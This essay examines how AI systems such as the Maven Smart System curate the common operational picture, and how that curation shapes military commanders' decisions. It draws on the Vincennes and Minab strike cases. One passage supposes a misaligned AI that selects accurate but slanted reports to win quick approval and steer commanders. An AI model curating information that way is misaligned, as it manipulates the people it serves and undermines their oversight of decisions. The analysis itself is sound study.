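# AI Control of the Common Operational Picture and Its Influence on Military Commanders

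## What a common operational picture is and who has authority over it

A common operational picture, or COP, is a display of friendly, enemy and neutral forces and events that several military headquarters share. It is usually a digital map with symbols for ships, aircraft, units and installations. Each symbol is linked to a record of what the staff believe the object is, where it is and where it is heading. Commanders use the display to plan and follow operations, and they often learn from it that they need to make a decision.

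Few commanders look at the radar returns, intercepted signals and patrol reports behind the common operational picture. Other people choose what it shows, and software increasingly makes some of those choices. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies into Common Operating Picture* (Pfaff and Hickey, 2025) examines how AI could automate the production of the picture. One of its cases is the Maven Smart System, a US military platform for combining battlefield data. Such a system has no authority to give orders, but much of what a commander knows about the battle may pass through it.

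### One picture or many

Before the digital COP, headquarters worked from paper maps with transparent overlays, according to *Common operational picture*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Citizendium. Soldiers had a cynical saying that "battles are always fought at the junction of two maps", and a shared display offered a way to avoid this problem by giving everyone the same map.

The US Department of Defense defined the common operational picture as "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command", according to Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* (2003). By then, officials were already moving away from the idea of an identical display. They wanted a user-defined operational picture (UDOP), in which people pull the information they need, and argued that staffs could understand the same events without all looking at the same view. Nextgov's *User-Oriented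 Netcentric Warfare* (2007) quoted the reason given by Cheryl Roby, a deputy assistant secretary of defense: "The user is the one who knows what they need". Sõnaveeb's *COP* entry, in Estonia's military terminology database, includes both the single identical display and a picture "tailored to the user's requirements" that rests on common data.

The move from one identical display to tailored displays changed where the choice of what to show is made. A single display applies one set of choices to everyone, so anything left out is missing everywhere. Two headquarters with tailored displays can hold different pictures of the same data, and neither necessarily knows what the other's filters remove.

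NATO's current *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) describes the joint COP as a single picture that integrates the "recognized pictures" of subordinate commands. A recognized picture is the processed picture that each command keeps of its own part of the fight, such as the air or the sea. The joint headquarters then adds layers for intelligence, logistics, medical support, engineering, cyberspace, the environment and civil factors.

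The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2008) set out who keeps which picture in US forces. The Joint Chiefs have since replaced this instruction, so details will have changed, but it shows how a report moves from node to node. A joint task force, a command made up of several services for one mission, keeps a common tactical picture of where forces are now and where they are likely to go. Above it, a combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a whole region, keeps the theatre COP, which merges selected parts of the tactical picture with weather, logistics, intelligence and the status of forces. The regional commander uses it to plan and to see whether an operation is going as intended. US Strategic Command combined the theatre pictures into a global one, which went into operation in June 2006. In Washington,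 the Secretary of Defense used the COP for strategic direction, and the Joint Staff used it to answer their seniors' questions without having to ask commanders in the field. The picture generally becomes broader, older and more selective at higher levels of command.

### From sensor to commander

Suppose a patrol ship's radar picks up an unidentified vessel at night. The operator or the radar's software must first recognize the echo as an object. If either dismisses it as clutter, no record of it goes up the reporting chain.

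The report may then go to a joint intelligence operations center, where an analyst compares it with other material, adds context and changes the wording. For example, "small vessel, 12 knots, no lights" might become "suspect, possible minelayer", with or without an attached note giving the reasons. The analysis also takes time, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the officers who maintain the picture to pay particular attention to the age of such data.

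The report then goes to a correlation site, typically the headquarters of a task force or of one of its components. There, a track manager decides whether the report concerns a vessel that already has a track, which is the system's record of one object over time, with an identity and a number. A matching error either merges two vessels into one symbol or shows one vessel twice on the map. The Joint Chiefs call the matching "correlation" and use "fusion" for the next step, in which the manager or the software adds further data and consolidates all reports on one object into a single track. (Sensor fusion, a common engineering term, means combining reports from several sensors into one estimate of what an object is, where it is and how it moves.)

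Under the 2008 rules, only the authority that reported a track could normally merge or delete it. The theatre's own track manager and designated correlation sites could overrule that authority only if they had enough information to prove the track erroneous. These restrictions made sense because the software that synchronised the servers distributed correlation and fusion results throughout the network, so one manager's mistake could appear on the maps of many headquarters. The Joint Chiefs also warned that connections nobody had accounted for could cause "unintended modifications to the COP".

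The Joint Chiefs of Staff set desired limits on how stale a track could become. The limit was three minutes for any aircraft, but for surface ships it depended on the label: 15 minutes for a friendly ship, six hours for a neutral or unknown one, and 24 hours for a suspect or hostile one. An analyst who changed a ship's label from "unknown" to "suspect" therefore quadrupled how long an old position remained acceptable. The Joint Chiefs also asked for "extreme caution" before anyone deleted a track, in case relevant information was lost.

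The theatre's fusion center receives data from the correlation sites, resolves conflicts in it and forwards what it considers appropriate to "Top COP", the server that hosts the theatre commander's picture. Standing rules already limit what reaches the center. Where reporting is not automatic, a command may restrict manual entries to the most operationally significant items. The land component normally reports conventional ground forces down to at least two echelons below its own headquarters, so smaller units may never appear in the picture.

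Duty officers on the watch floor monitor the display around the clock, and users there filter the picture by area and role. An officer who notices the vessel has to decide whether to tell anyone and how to word the report. The sighting may reach the commander as one line in a morning briefing, such as "possible minelayer, northern approach, under observation." That line probably leaves out the vessel's speed, the time of the sighting and any doubts the analyst had.

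All of this is ordinary staff work, and doctrine requires it. NATO says the main goal of information management is to reduce information to its "minimum essential elements", and warns that a badly managed volume of information can restrict a commander's awareness. The only open question is who reduces the information and by what standard.

### Who builds the picture and who decides

In armed forces, the staff traditionally inform and the commander decides. NATO defines command as an authority "vested in a member of the armed forces", and makes providing information for the commander's decisions the main effort of a staff. Intelligence staff supply most of the picture's information on hostile and neutral forces. Operations staff supply the information on friendly forces, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff held the operational community responsible for the quality of the whole picture. In a NATO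 task force, the chief of staff should manage the flow of information. The commander may depart from the staff's advice and even from doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* describes the commander's judgment on its front page as "paramount in all situations".

The commander also has authority over the picture. Under the 2008 rules, each combatant commander had ultimate responsibility for managing the theatre COP and had to determine what information the mission needed. A commander therefore has the right to make decisions and to set what the display should contain, but delegates the daily choices about the display to other people. This delegation can increase others' influence over the commander's decisions without anyone breaking a rule.

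Commanders can steer the people who build the picture by using commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs), a short list that tells the staff in advance what they must bring forward. NDU Press (2024) gives the US joint definition of CCIRs as "elements of information the commander identifies as being critical to timely decision making". The list consists of priority intelligence requirements, which deal chiefly with the adversary, and friendly force information requirements, which deal with the commander's own side. A commander with a brigade in reserve might list "enemy armour crosses the river" and "the reserve has less than two days' fuel", because either event would force a decision about when to commit the brigade.

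NATO keeps the list short by tying it to the decisions the commander expects to make, and has commanders and staff review it as the situation changes. Staff may recommend entries, but only the commander approves them. Marine Corps University's *2-31 CCIRs* has the same rule for US Marines in nearly the same words. The staff still has some influence, since whoever drafts the list proposes what the commander will later treat as important.

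In practice, staff processes often fail to provide the information commanders need for their decisions, according to observers of several recent exercises quoted in *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO*, a U.S. Army article on large-scale combat operations. A commander's personal attention to intelligence seems to help. A group of intelligence officers writing in War on the Rocks judged that the best US operational commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan had "owned" their intelligence effort. General Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, stressed to them that he had to brief his intelligence team on his priorities first. This evidence comes from interviews and experience, so it cannot show how much difference the attention made.

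A CCIR is also limited, even with diligence, to what the commander thought to ask about, so it is unlikely to cover a real surprise. Someone must still judge whether a report of "heavy vehicles near the bridge" counts as armour crossing the river.

### Authority, curation and framing

Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision, whoever holds that right. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built a well-known economic model on this distinction. Curation covers the choices made in detecting, merging, selecting, ranking, labelling and summarising collected data to produce what a commander sees. Framing means presenting material, whether true or false, in a way that makes one reading of it more likely.

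An officer without the authority to order a strike might still choose which ten of 400 reports reach the person who has it. If 40 of the reports suggest that an enemy is preparing to attack and the other 360 describe routine movement, a proportionate selection would contain one alarming report and nine routine ones. The officer could instead send ten alarming reports or ten routine ones, and every report sent could still be accurate.

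An officer who can send the commander only ten reports has to curate them. Sending only alarming reports also frames the situation, whether the officer wants a strike or simply thinks warnings deserve the space. No selection is neutral for every purpose, and even a proportionate one is slanted if its single alarming report is the one that matters. The commander keeps formal authority throughout.

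The officer's real authority depends on how the commander would respond to the reports. If ten alarming reports would lead the commander to strike and ten dull ones would not, the officer who selects them has in effect made the decision, but the selection changes nothing if the commander would strike in either case. The selection also matters much less if the commander asks for the other 390 reports or has a second officer read the same pile. A commander's critical information requirement (CCIR) that names signs of an attack would limit the officer too, by requiring some of the 40 to be passed on. An officer in the same job can therefore have almost complete control over one decision and hardly any over another.

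An AI system can do this officer's job, and its selection can go wrong without any deliberate plan. Richard Farnell, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute, writes that AI systems "shape attention, filter conditions, and weight information", and that poorly framed ones can steer users away from the commander's intent. He adds that people with different assumptions can reach incompatible conclusions from the same data, so a shared display does not guarantee that anyone will notice the steering. Farnell argues from professional experience rather than experiment, but he describes the officer's position well.

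A harder case is a misaligned AI system, which pursues aims its operators did not intend and selects information to serve those aims. It can do this without breaking down or reporting anything false. For example, a system trained to win quick approval might come to favour reports that commanders accept without questions.

In both cases a human commander still gives the order, which neither the officer nor the AI system can do. How close can controlling the picture come to controlling the decision, and under what conditions?

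## How AI systems decide what appears in the picture

In the example of the patrol ship, people did most of the work between the radar and the morning briefing. Software can now do part of that work at every stage. It detects objects, matches reports to tracks, labels the tracks, ranks them and summarises the result, usually in that order. It discards some information at every step, often under a rule an engineer set long before the operation began.

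### Detection

A detection model examines an image, or a stretch of radar or signal data, and scores each candidate object. A shape in a satellite photograph might score 0.83 for "missile launcher". The score measures how closely the shape resembles the launchers in the model's training data, and it equals a real probability only if engineers have checked the scores against known cases. The software then draws a box or symbol only for objects that score above a threshold.

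In a hypothetical region with 10,000 objects, 100 are launchers. With a strict threshold, an AI system detects 70 of the launchers and raises about 50 false alarms. With a loose threshold, it detects 95 and raises about 1,980. The loose threshold therefore adds 25 launchers and about 1,930 false alarms, or about 77 false alarms for each additional launcher. An analyst who spends a minute on each alert could clear the strict set in two hours but would need nearly 35 hours for the loose set.

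A commander who fears a missile attack on a city may prefer a loose detection threshold that produces 2,000 false alarms to a strict one that misses 30 launchers. A commander who is about to bomb everything on the list should prefer the strict threshold, and may want an even stricter one. If both work from the same picture, its threshold will suit only one of them.

In the US military's Maven Smart System, computer-vision models find potential targets in live satellite or drone video and a yellow box appears around each one, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Analysts can review and correct these labels. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) put the accuracy of Maven's object identification at roughly 60 percent. This figure is hard to interpret because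 it does not separate missed objects from false alarms. In the invented case, a detector that never reported anything would be correct on 99 percent of the objects but miss every launcher.

Users can see false alarms and complain about them, but a missed launcher looks the same on the map as empty ground, so nobody complains about it. Complaints will therefore tend to push a detection threshold upwards, even where misses are the more dangerous error. Users are also unlikely to notice that the picture omits a type of object that engineers never trained the model to recognise, such as a new kind of launcher.

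### Matching reports to tracks

If a track shows a vessel heading north at 12 knots, the vessel should be three nautical miles further north after fifteen minutes. Tracking software calculates this expected position, with a margin of error for the sensor and any turn, and then searches for new reports nearby. Its designers set a "gate", the largest distance from the expected position at which a report still counts as the same object. If the margin is one mile and the gate is three times the margin, a report two miles from the expected position updates the old track. If the gate is only one and a half times the margin, the same report starts a new track, and the map shows two vessels.

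In crowded waters, several reports may fit several tracks. The software then scores the possible pairings and usually keeps the best set. Some systems keep rival pairings until later reports make one more likely, but the map normally shows only the one that currently scores best.

Sensor fusion can also hide a disagreement between reports once software assigns them to one track. A standard method averages the reports, weighting each by one divided by the square of its margin of error. If a radar places a ship 10 miles along a coast, give or take one mile, and a second sensor places it at 14 miles, give or take two, the weights are 1 and 1/4. The fused position is then (10 + 14/4) / 1.25, or 10.8 miles. Its margin is 1/√1.25, or about 0.9 miles, which is smaller than either sensor's margin even though the reports are 4 miles apart.

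The two sensors disagreed by four miles, but the map now shows a single position that appears more precise than either sensor could give. The gap is 1.8 times their combined margin of error, so a system that accepts gaps of up to three times that margin would treat the two reports as the same ship. If there were really two ships, the map has lost one and put the other in the wrong place. A user may be able to find the original reports in the track's history, but the single symbol gives no reason to look there.

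### Assigning an identity

A track also needs a label. A classifier might estimate a 55 percent chance that an object is a launcher, a 40 percent chance that it is a fuel truck and a 5 percent chance that it is a decoy. The map normally has room for one symbol, so it shows a launcher and leaves out the 45 percent chance that the object is something else.

Labels come from images and from other sources, including aircraft transponders, which are radio devices that answer a signal with a code, and the flight schedules and databases of known installations that headquarters keep. Commands set the criteria for calling something hostile, and software or an operator applies them. The label then affects later steps. It usually affects how high a track ranks, and under the 2008 US rules it determined how old a ship's last position could be.

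CSIS stresses that human analysts remain responsible for validating AI-generated labels, and that Maven lets them do this quickly. Validation can catch a truck mislabeled as a launcher. It is much less useful when the AI fails to mark a launcher at all, because the analyst has no label to check. A label can also stay in use after the facts behind it have changed, since later users may see the symbol without learning who chose it, when, or on what evidence.

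### USS Vincennes and track 4474

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. O'Connor (2026) points out in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the ship had no AI to speak of. It did have Aegis, an advanced combat system that tracked objects by radar and shared the tracks with other ships.

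The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Aegis picked up the airliner and gave it track number 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft as 4131. The linked systems correctly matched the two tracks and kept 4131 for the airliner. In the usual reconstruction, the system then reassigned 4474 to a US military aircraft that was descending far from the fight. When the captain, Will Rogers, asked what 4474 was doing, he received an accurate report on that aircraft instead of the airliner.

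The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered data from the ship's recordings, which showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. Several of the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them and gaining speed. One operator had also read a military code. The investigators thought this code came from another aircraft, at Bandar Abbas, because the operator's equipment was still interrogating the airfield after the airliner had left. An officer warned that the contact might be a commercial flight. The ship fired two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

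The Navy's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously interpreted the data to fit the attack they expected. Critics of the design reply that the large displays did not show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive readings on a small screen to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Aegis also gave no prominent warning when a track number was reassigned to a different aircraft. The investigators recommended better altitude displays. David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, put much of the blame on the captain's aggressiveness, while Iran maintained that the attack was deliberate.

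The reassigned number better explains the report that the aircraft was descending than the belief that it was an F-14, which more likely came from the stray military code and the crew's expectations. These explanations can each be partly true. The system held the correct altitude throughout, but that did not help people who looked it up under the wrong number or misread it.

### Ranking and alerting

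Even a good detector finds more than a commander can look at, so software or staff shorten the results to a list. The table applies a top-50 list to the hypothetical launcher case.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found, out of 100 | 70 | 95 |
| False alarms | about 50 | about 1,980 |
| Total alerts | about 120 | about 2,075 |
| Share of alerts that are launchers | 58% | 4.6% |
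| Launchers in the top 50 if the ranking is perfect | 50 | 50 |
| Launchers in the top 50 if rank is unrelated to whether an alert is correct | about 29 | about 2 |

With a perfect ranking, both lists contain 50 launchers. The 25 extra launchers that the loose threshold found make no difference to the commander, because the list has no room for them. But suppose the software ranks alerts by how close they are to friendly troops, and launchers are no more likely than false alarms to be close. The strict list then contains about 29 launchers, and the loose list contains only about two, even though the loose threshold makes the detector more sensitive.

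If the software ranks alerts by the detector's own score, both thresholds produce the same list, because loosening the threshold only adds objects with lower scores, which go to the bottom. An officer who asked for a more sensitive setting would see no change in the top 50 and might conclude that there was nothing more to find. A line reading "50 of 2,075 shown" would show how many alerts were left out, but not what they were.

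Rankings often combine several factors, and the weights can decide the order. Suppose launcher A scores 0.9 for threat and 0.2 for closeness, while launcher B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With weights of 0.7 for threat and 0.3 for closeness, A leads by 0.69 to 0.59. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, B leads by 0.68 to 0.48. Both rankings use the same accurate inputs, so a fact-check would find no error in either. Whoever sets the weights judges what matters in the battle, and the commander may never have seen that judgment.

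The system also interrupts the user with an alert when an item's score passes a second threshold. Items on the map that score below it trigger no alert, so a busy officer may not notice them. Designers have to keep alerts rare, or users will start to ignore them.

Maven also ranks the means of attack. According to CSIS, its recommendation algorithm proposes aircraft or other assets for a strike, which the user can compare by time, distance and fuel. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* compares choosing targets in Maven to ordering takeout from a menu of suggestions. With such a menu, the user can choose any item and could in principle ask for something else, but starts from the suggestions.

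Some developers also want software to work out what the commander needs to know. iHLS's *When AI Starts Making Faster Battlefield Decisions Than Humans* describes a system that filters out inputs it rates as irrelevant and identifies "critical information requirements", the unknowns on which an operation may depend. Under current doctrine, only the commander approves these requirements. The system reportedly sped up decisions by more than 40 percent in simulations, but the figure is second-hand and does not show how often the filter dropped something important. The system also usefully flagged some gaps in the intelligence, such as enemy units that nobody had located.

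### Summaries in prose

A large language model, which is trained on a huge body of writing to generate text, can summarize the ranked material in a paragraph. Developers and users give the model instructions about length and subject, but no one writes an explicit rule for what to leave out. The model's training largely determines which details and uncertainties the summary includes.

Suppose three reports mention launchers moving north. One is nine hours old, one comes from an unreliable source, and the third probably repeats the first. A model might write "multiple reports indicate launchers moving north". Each word is defensible, but the commander would probably take it to mean that several independent observers had just seen the same thing. A second run on the same reports might mention these doubts, so even a careful test of one summary is weak evidence about the next.

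According to CSIS, documentation by Palantir, which builds Maven, describes separate tools for analysing documents that users upload, providing interactive assistants and building functions that run on language models. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and maps for the US government, said that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns in them over time. If computer vision missed an object, it would also be missing from the pattern, and the language model's text would give no sign of the gap.

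Officials say the military uses Maven to process about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Reading that much at a page a minute would take 12,500 people working eight hours a day. If a summary links to its sources, a reader can check what it includes, but finding what it omits would mean searching the original text, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

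### The Maven Smart System in use

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. Much of the public information about the resulting system comes from the Pentagon and Palantir, which both have an interest in its success. Journalists and analysts have added details, some from anonymous sources.

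Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven had combined radar signals, imagery, electronic communications and other data into a "common operating picture" in the war on Iran, as Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Stanley said that Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems and let commanders go from finding a target to attacking it on one screen. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that AI tools helped leaders "cut through the noise". In this campaign, software did part of the work of deciding what counted as noise.

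According to Terrill, officials told reporters that they had used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war. Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, but that total covers all US strikes and does not show how many of the targets Maven had proposed. Neither figure shows how many targets were correct. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries deploy such systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. In his view, the systems do not address whether striking more targets faster leads to victory. A commander who sees the war mostly as a list of targets may easily overlook that question.

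Palantir claims that Maven's user base has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS estimated that Maven had roughly 80,000 users by applying this claimed growth rate to a reported 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says in its documentation that Maven's interfaces share a "live, synchronized view" of the battlespace. Some of the company's public demonstrations, including one from 2023 in which an analyst asks an AI assistant for courses of action, show planned features, so they are weak evidence of what units had in the field.

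Most of the detail comes from reporters and outside analysts. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it five times faster again. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), in a story based on Washington Post interviews, cited five people familiar with the matter who said that the Israeli military was also using Maven.

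According to CSIS, an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 found that about 20 people using Maven could match the targeting performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. An exercise is easier than a war, so the comparison may overstate Maven's performance. If the comparison is even roughly right, far fewer people now handle the material before it reaches the commander, so there are fewer people who might notice an error.

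Sources disagree about how much Claude, Anthropic's language model, contributed to US targeting in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Klare writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to generate target lists and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* calls Claude an add-on that helps to synchronise other parts of Maven and does not directly recommend targets. It adds that Maven's data fusion is older than any large language model. Part of the disagreement may come from the interface, since a chat assistant that fetches a ranked list from another module would appear to its user to have produced the list itself. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic, which had been the only supplier of Maven's language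 models, and is signing up others.

Maven is becoming a permanent part of US command. In March 2026, the deputy secretary of defense ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget, and moved its oversight to Stanley's office. CSIS reports that the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in the 2027 budget. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that by September every US combatant command used Maven and Stanley's office was adding logistics, readiness, supply and budget data. The Army has added Maven to the core curriculum of its staff college for mid-career officers. NATO allies also use it, and the Pentagon is working with its closest intelligence partners and a few other allies in NATO and Asia to work out what they need.

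### Machine-made intelligence and the Marine Corps' reports

Some intelligence now reaches senior leaders without an analyst having worked on it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses a template that labels AI-made products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, speaking as the agency's director, said the label means that what readers see "has not been touched by human hands". He wanted commanders, the secretary of defense and the president to know this so they could ask further questions.

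The label includes a matrix that distinguishes between a machine interpreting the image and a machine distributing the product. Automatically distributing a human analyst's judgment is a much smaller change than automating the judgment. Software writes the label using information in the product. The agency declined to release the template or its full text. Whitworth described the label as showing how the product was made, which does not reveal what the software detected and rejected. Whitworth also said that a human may need to double-check the model in areas such as targeting and warning.

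The Marine Corps has automated an earlier part of the chain, the reports that units send to headquarters. Marines used to write situation reports as documents, which staff compiled and passed from command to command. Since 7 July 2026, all Marine units have had to use the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), a tool inside Maven (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*). They enter structured data instead of narrative, and AI tools combine it into a continuously updated dashboard. Lieutenant General Jay Bargeron, a deputy commandant, said that ODIN would reduce administrative work and give Marines information in near real time.

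The people who design a reporting form partly determine what a commander can learn from it. If 50 units fill in the same fields for fuel, ammunition and location, headquarters can compare them at a glance. But a platoon leader who thinks a village has become strangely quiet needs a field for that, or at least a box for remarks that someone will read. The old process also lost information because staff at each level condensed the reports they received, so ODIN may deliver some details that a tired officer would have cut.

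Use of Maven in the Marine Corps has grown since. About 5,500 Marines used it in the month before an August training summit, Terrill reports, and a licence that took effect on 1 October opened it to every Marine command, including the reserves. The previous one covered only certain units and one classified network.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had not released its investigation's findings by 26 November. Public information about the inquiry comes from officials who spoke to reporters. A UN fact-finding mission has published its own report.

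The accounts from the US inquiry agree most closely about the problems with the data. According to Defense One, the school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military base and was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. The US target database still listed the site as military. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. It remains unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target.

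The UN mission instead found that the United States had relied, without adequate verification, on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, as Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The US government rejected the report.

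The role of AI is less settled. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed human error. According to Klare, a preliminary Central Command assessment found that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he still calls AI's role unclear. Officials who later described the internal investigation to Bloomberg listed heavy dependence on AI among the causes, along with faulty intelligence and dated imagery. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Such reliance would be automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants.

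None of this establishes that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school, as The New Indian Express notes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Palantir denied that it was responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and said nothing showed that its software was at fault. After the strike, the company built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

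## Three views of how much power the picture confers

None of the accounts of the Minab strike shows that software gave the order, but they leave open how much control over a decision a commander loses when the picture is faulty.

Writers on command and intelligence disagree about how much power the picture confers. Some argue that whoever controls the picture largely controls the decision. Others hold that a commander weighs the picture against other knowledge and may ignore it. A third group accepts that the picture has great influence but attributes that influence to the people who build, configure and run the system.

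Few writers hold any of these views in pure form. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph on AI in command systems, contains arguments for all three.

### Whoever controls the picture largely controls the decision

Supporters of this view can argue as follows:

1. A commander cannot examine most of the evidence about a battle and has to rely on conclusions that other people or machines draw from it.
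2. These conclusions arrive without most of their doubts, and a commander can seldom recover the doubts in time.
3. Whoever draws the conclusions therefore settles most of what the commander believes about the situation.
4. Once a commander believes a particular account of the situation, orders, doctrine and common sense leave little to choose.
5. Whoever controls the picture therefore largely controls the decision.

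The idea that doubts disappear as information moves up an organisation comes from organisation theory. *Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993; first published 1958) calls this uncertainty absorption, which occurs when people draw conclusions from evidence and pass on the conclusions instead of the evidence.

Suppose an analyst is 70 percent sure that a vessel is a minelayer. An officer reads "minelayer" and is 70 percent sure that such a ship would have mines on board. A second officer reads "minelayer with mines on board" and is 70 percent sure that it will lay them tonight. The commander hears that a minelayer is about to mine the northern approach. Each judgement was reasonable, but the chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent.

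March and Simon concluded from this that an organisation comes to depend on the summaries of people in direct contact with events, because others may disbelieve the facts these people supply but can rarely check them. Some people in this position use it deliberately to gain influence, and others gain influence without trying. Software does something similar when it marks an object on the map as a launcher because a classifier gave that label a 55 percent probability.

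Some evidence for this comes from outside the armed forces. *Uncertainty, Social Location and Influence in Decision Making*, a study of administrative and technical decisions, compared the influence of formal rank with that of informal communication roles. People who brought in information from outside the organisation had more influence when the task and its environment were more uncertain. War is very uncertain, so whoever supplies a commander's information should have more influence too. But senior managers were also influential, which suggests that the people with information did not simply displace them.

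Pfaff describes how staff spend more time testing what the picture means as AI takes over the sorting. In his example, a pattern-recognition model flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley because they are too far apart for a defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suspect the formation is a feint or is protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They then adjust the model to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation.

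The soldiers in this example do much of the reasoning, but they might have dismissed the formation as routine if the model had not flagged it. Pfaff writes that AI systems "shape the conditions under which commanders and staffs form beliefs". This claim goes further than saying that the systems supply facts, because it includes what people notice and find plausible.

*Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, applies a similar argument to rivalry between states. It predicts that military competition will increasingly be over control of the "decision-space", the set of choices a commander can see and make. On this account, an enemy who could influence the filters would not need to defeat the force that relied on them.

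A March 2026 paper posted on NATO's lessons-learned portal warns that commanders may have authority without comprehension. A commander in that position could sign an order and use the display to justify it, but could not explain why the display looked as it did. This is the author's argument, not NATO policy.

A lack of understanding proves little by itself, though. Pfaff points out that commanders and staffs already use tools without understanding how they work, and trust them because someone has calibrated them, procedures limit their use, and colleagues check and challenge the results. He worries more about opaque systems that also change what their users pay attention to, since users may then stop looking at what would reveal an error.

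Commanders also need filters. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), who studied how executives perceive their surroundings, noted that a person who perceived everything without distortion could not use a telephone beside a noisy street. A good filter makes information less accurate but easier to understand.

It is hard to learn from experience whether a filter is good. A baseball batter finds out at once whether he misjudged a pitch, but executives may wait a long time for results, which have many causes. Starbuck and Milliken add that executives learn mostly in stable periods, while perceptual errors may do the most damage in sudden upheavals. Commanders probably have the same problem, since they can use a system through years of peace without finding out how it filters information in a war.

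Critics mostly attack the fourth premise, that a commander who accepts an account of the situation has little left to choose. Pfaff cites the Vicksburg campaign in the American Civil War, in which the Union general Ulysses Grant rejected the accepted principle of secure supply lines. Grant left his supplies behind, moved between two enemy forces, crossed the Mississippi with an unprotected line of retreat, and took Vicksburg. His subordinate William Sherman knew the same situation but did not see the same possibilities. Pfaff allows that Grant may have been gambling under political pressure, but even then, the facts both men had did not determine what to do.

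Starbuck and Milliken also give critics some support. They observe that different perceptions can lead to similar actions, and similar perceptions to different ones. They also argue that hindsight makes perception look more decisive than it was. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, a presidential commission found data NASA should have taken more seriously and rules it should have enforced. NASA had bent the same rules before earlier flights, but those flights ended safely and no participant called the actions mistakes. Similarly, a historian who looks for a bad report behind a military disaster will usually find one.

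The fourth premise fits some decisions much better than others. Grant had time, several possible routes and a reason to take risks. An air-defence officer who believes that an enemy fighter is diving towards the ship has only minutes and few options, so that belief may almost entirely determine such an officer's decision.

### The picture is one input among several

People who think the picture has less power can argue as follows:

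1. A commander comes to the picture with a plan, orders from above and beliefs about the enemy.
2. Information also reaches the commander through other channels, such as subordinate commanders, allies and visits to units.
3. The evidence behind major decisions is usually ambiguous enough to support several readings.
4. The commander's beliefs, doctrine and orders then decide between the readings, and the commander can refuse any recommendation.
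5. The picture therefore informs major decisions but seldom settles them.

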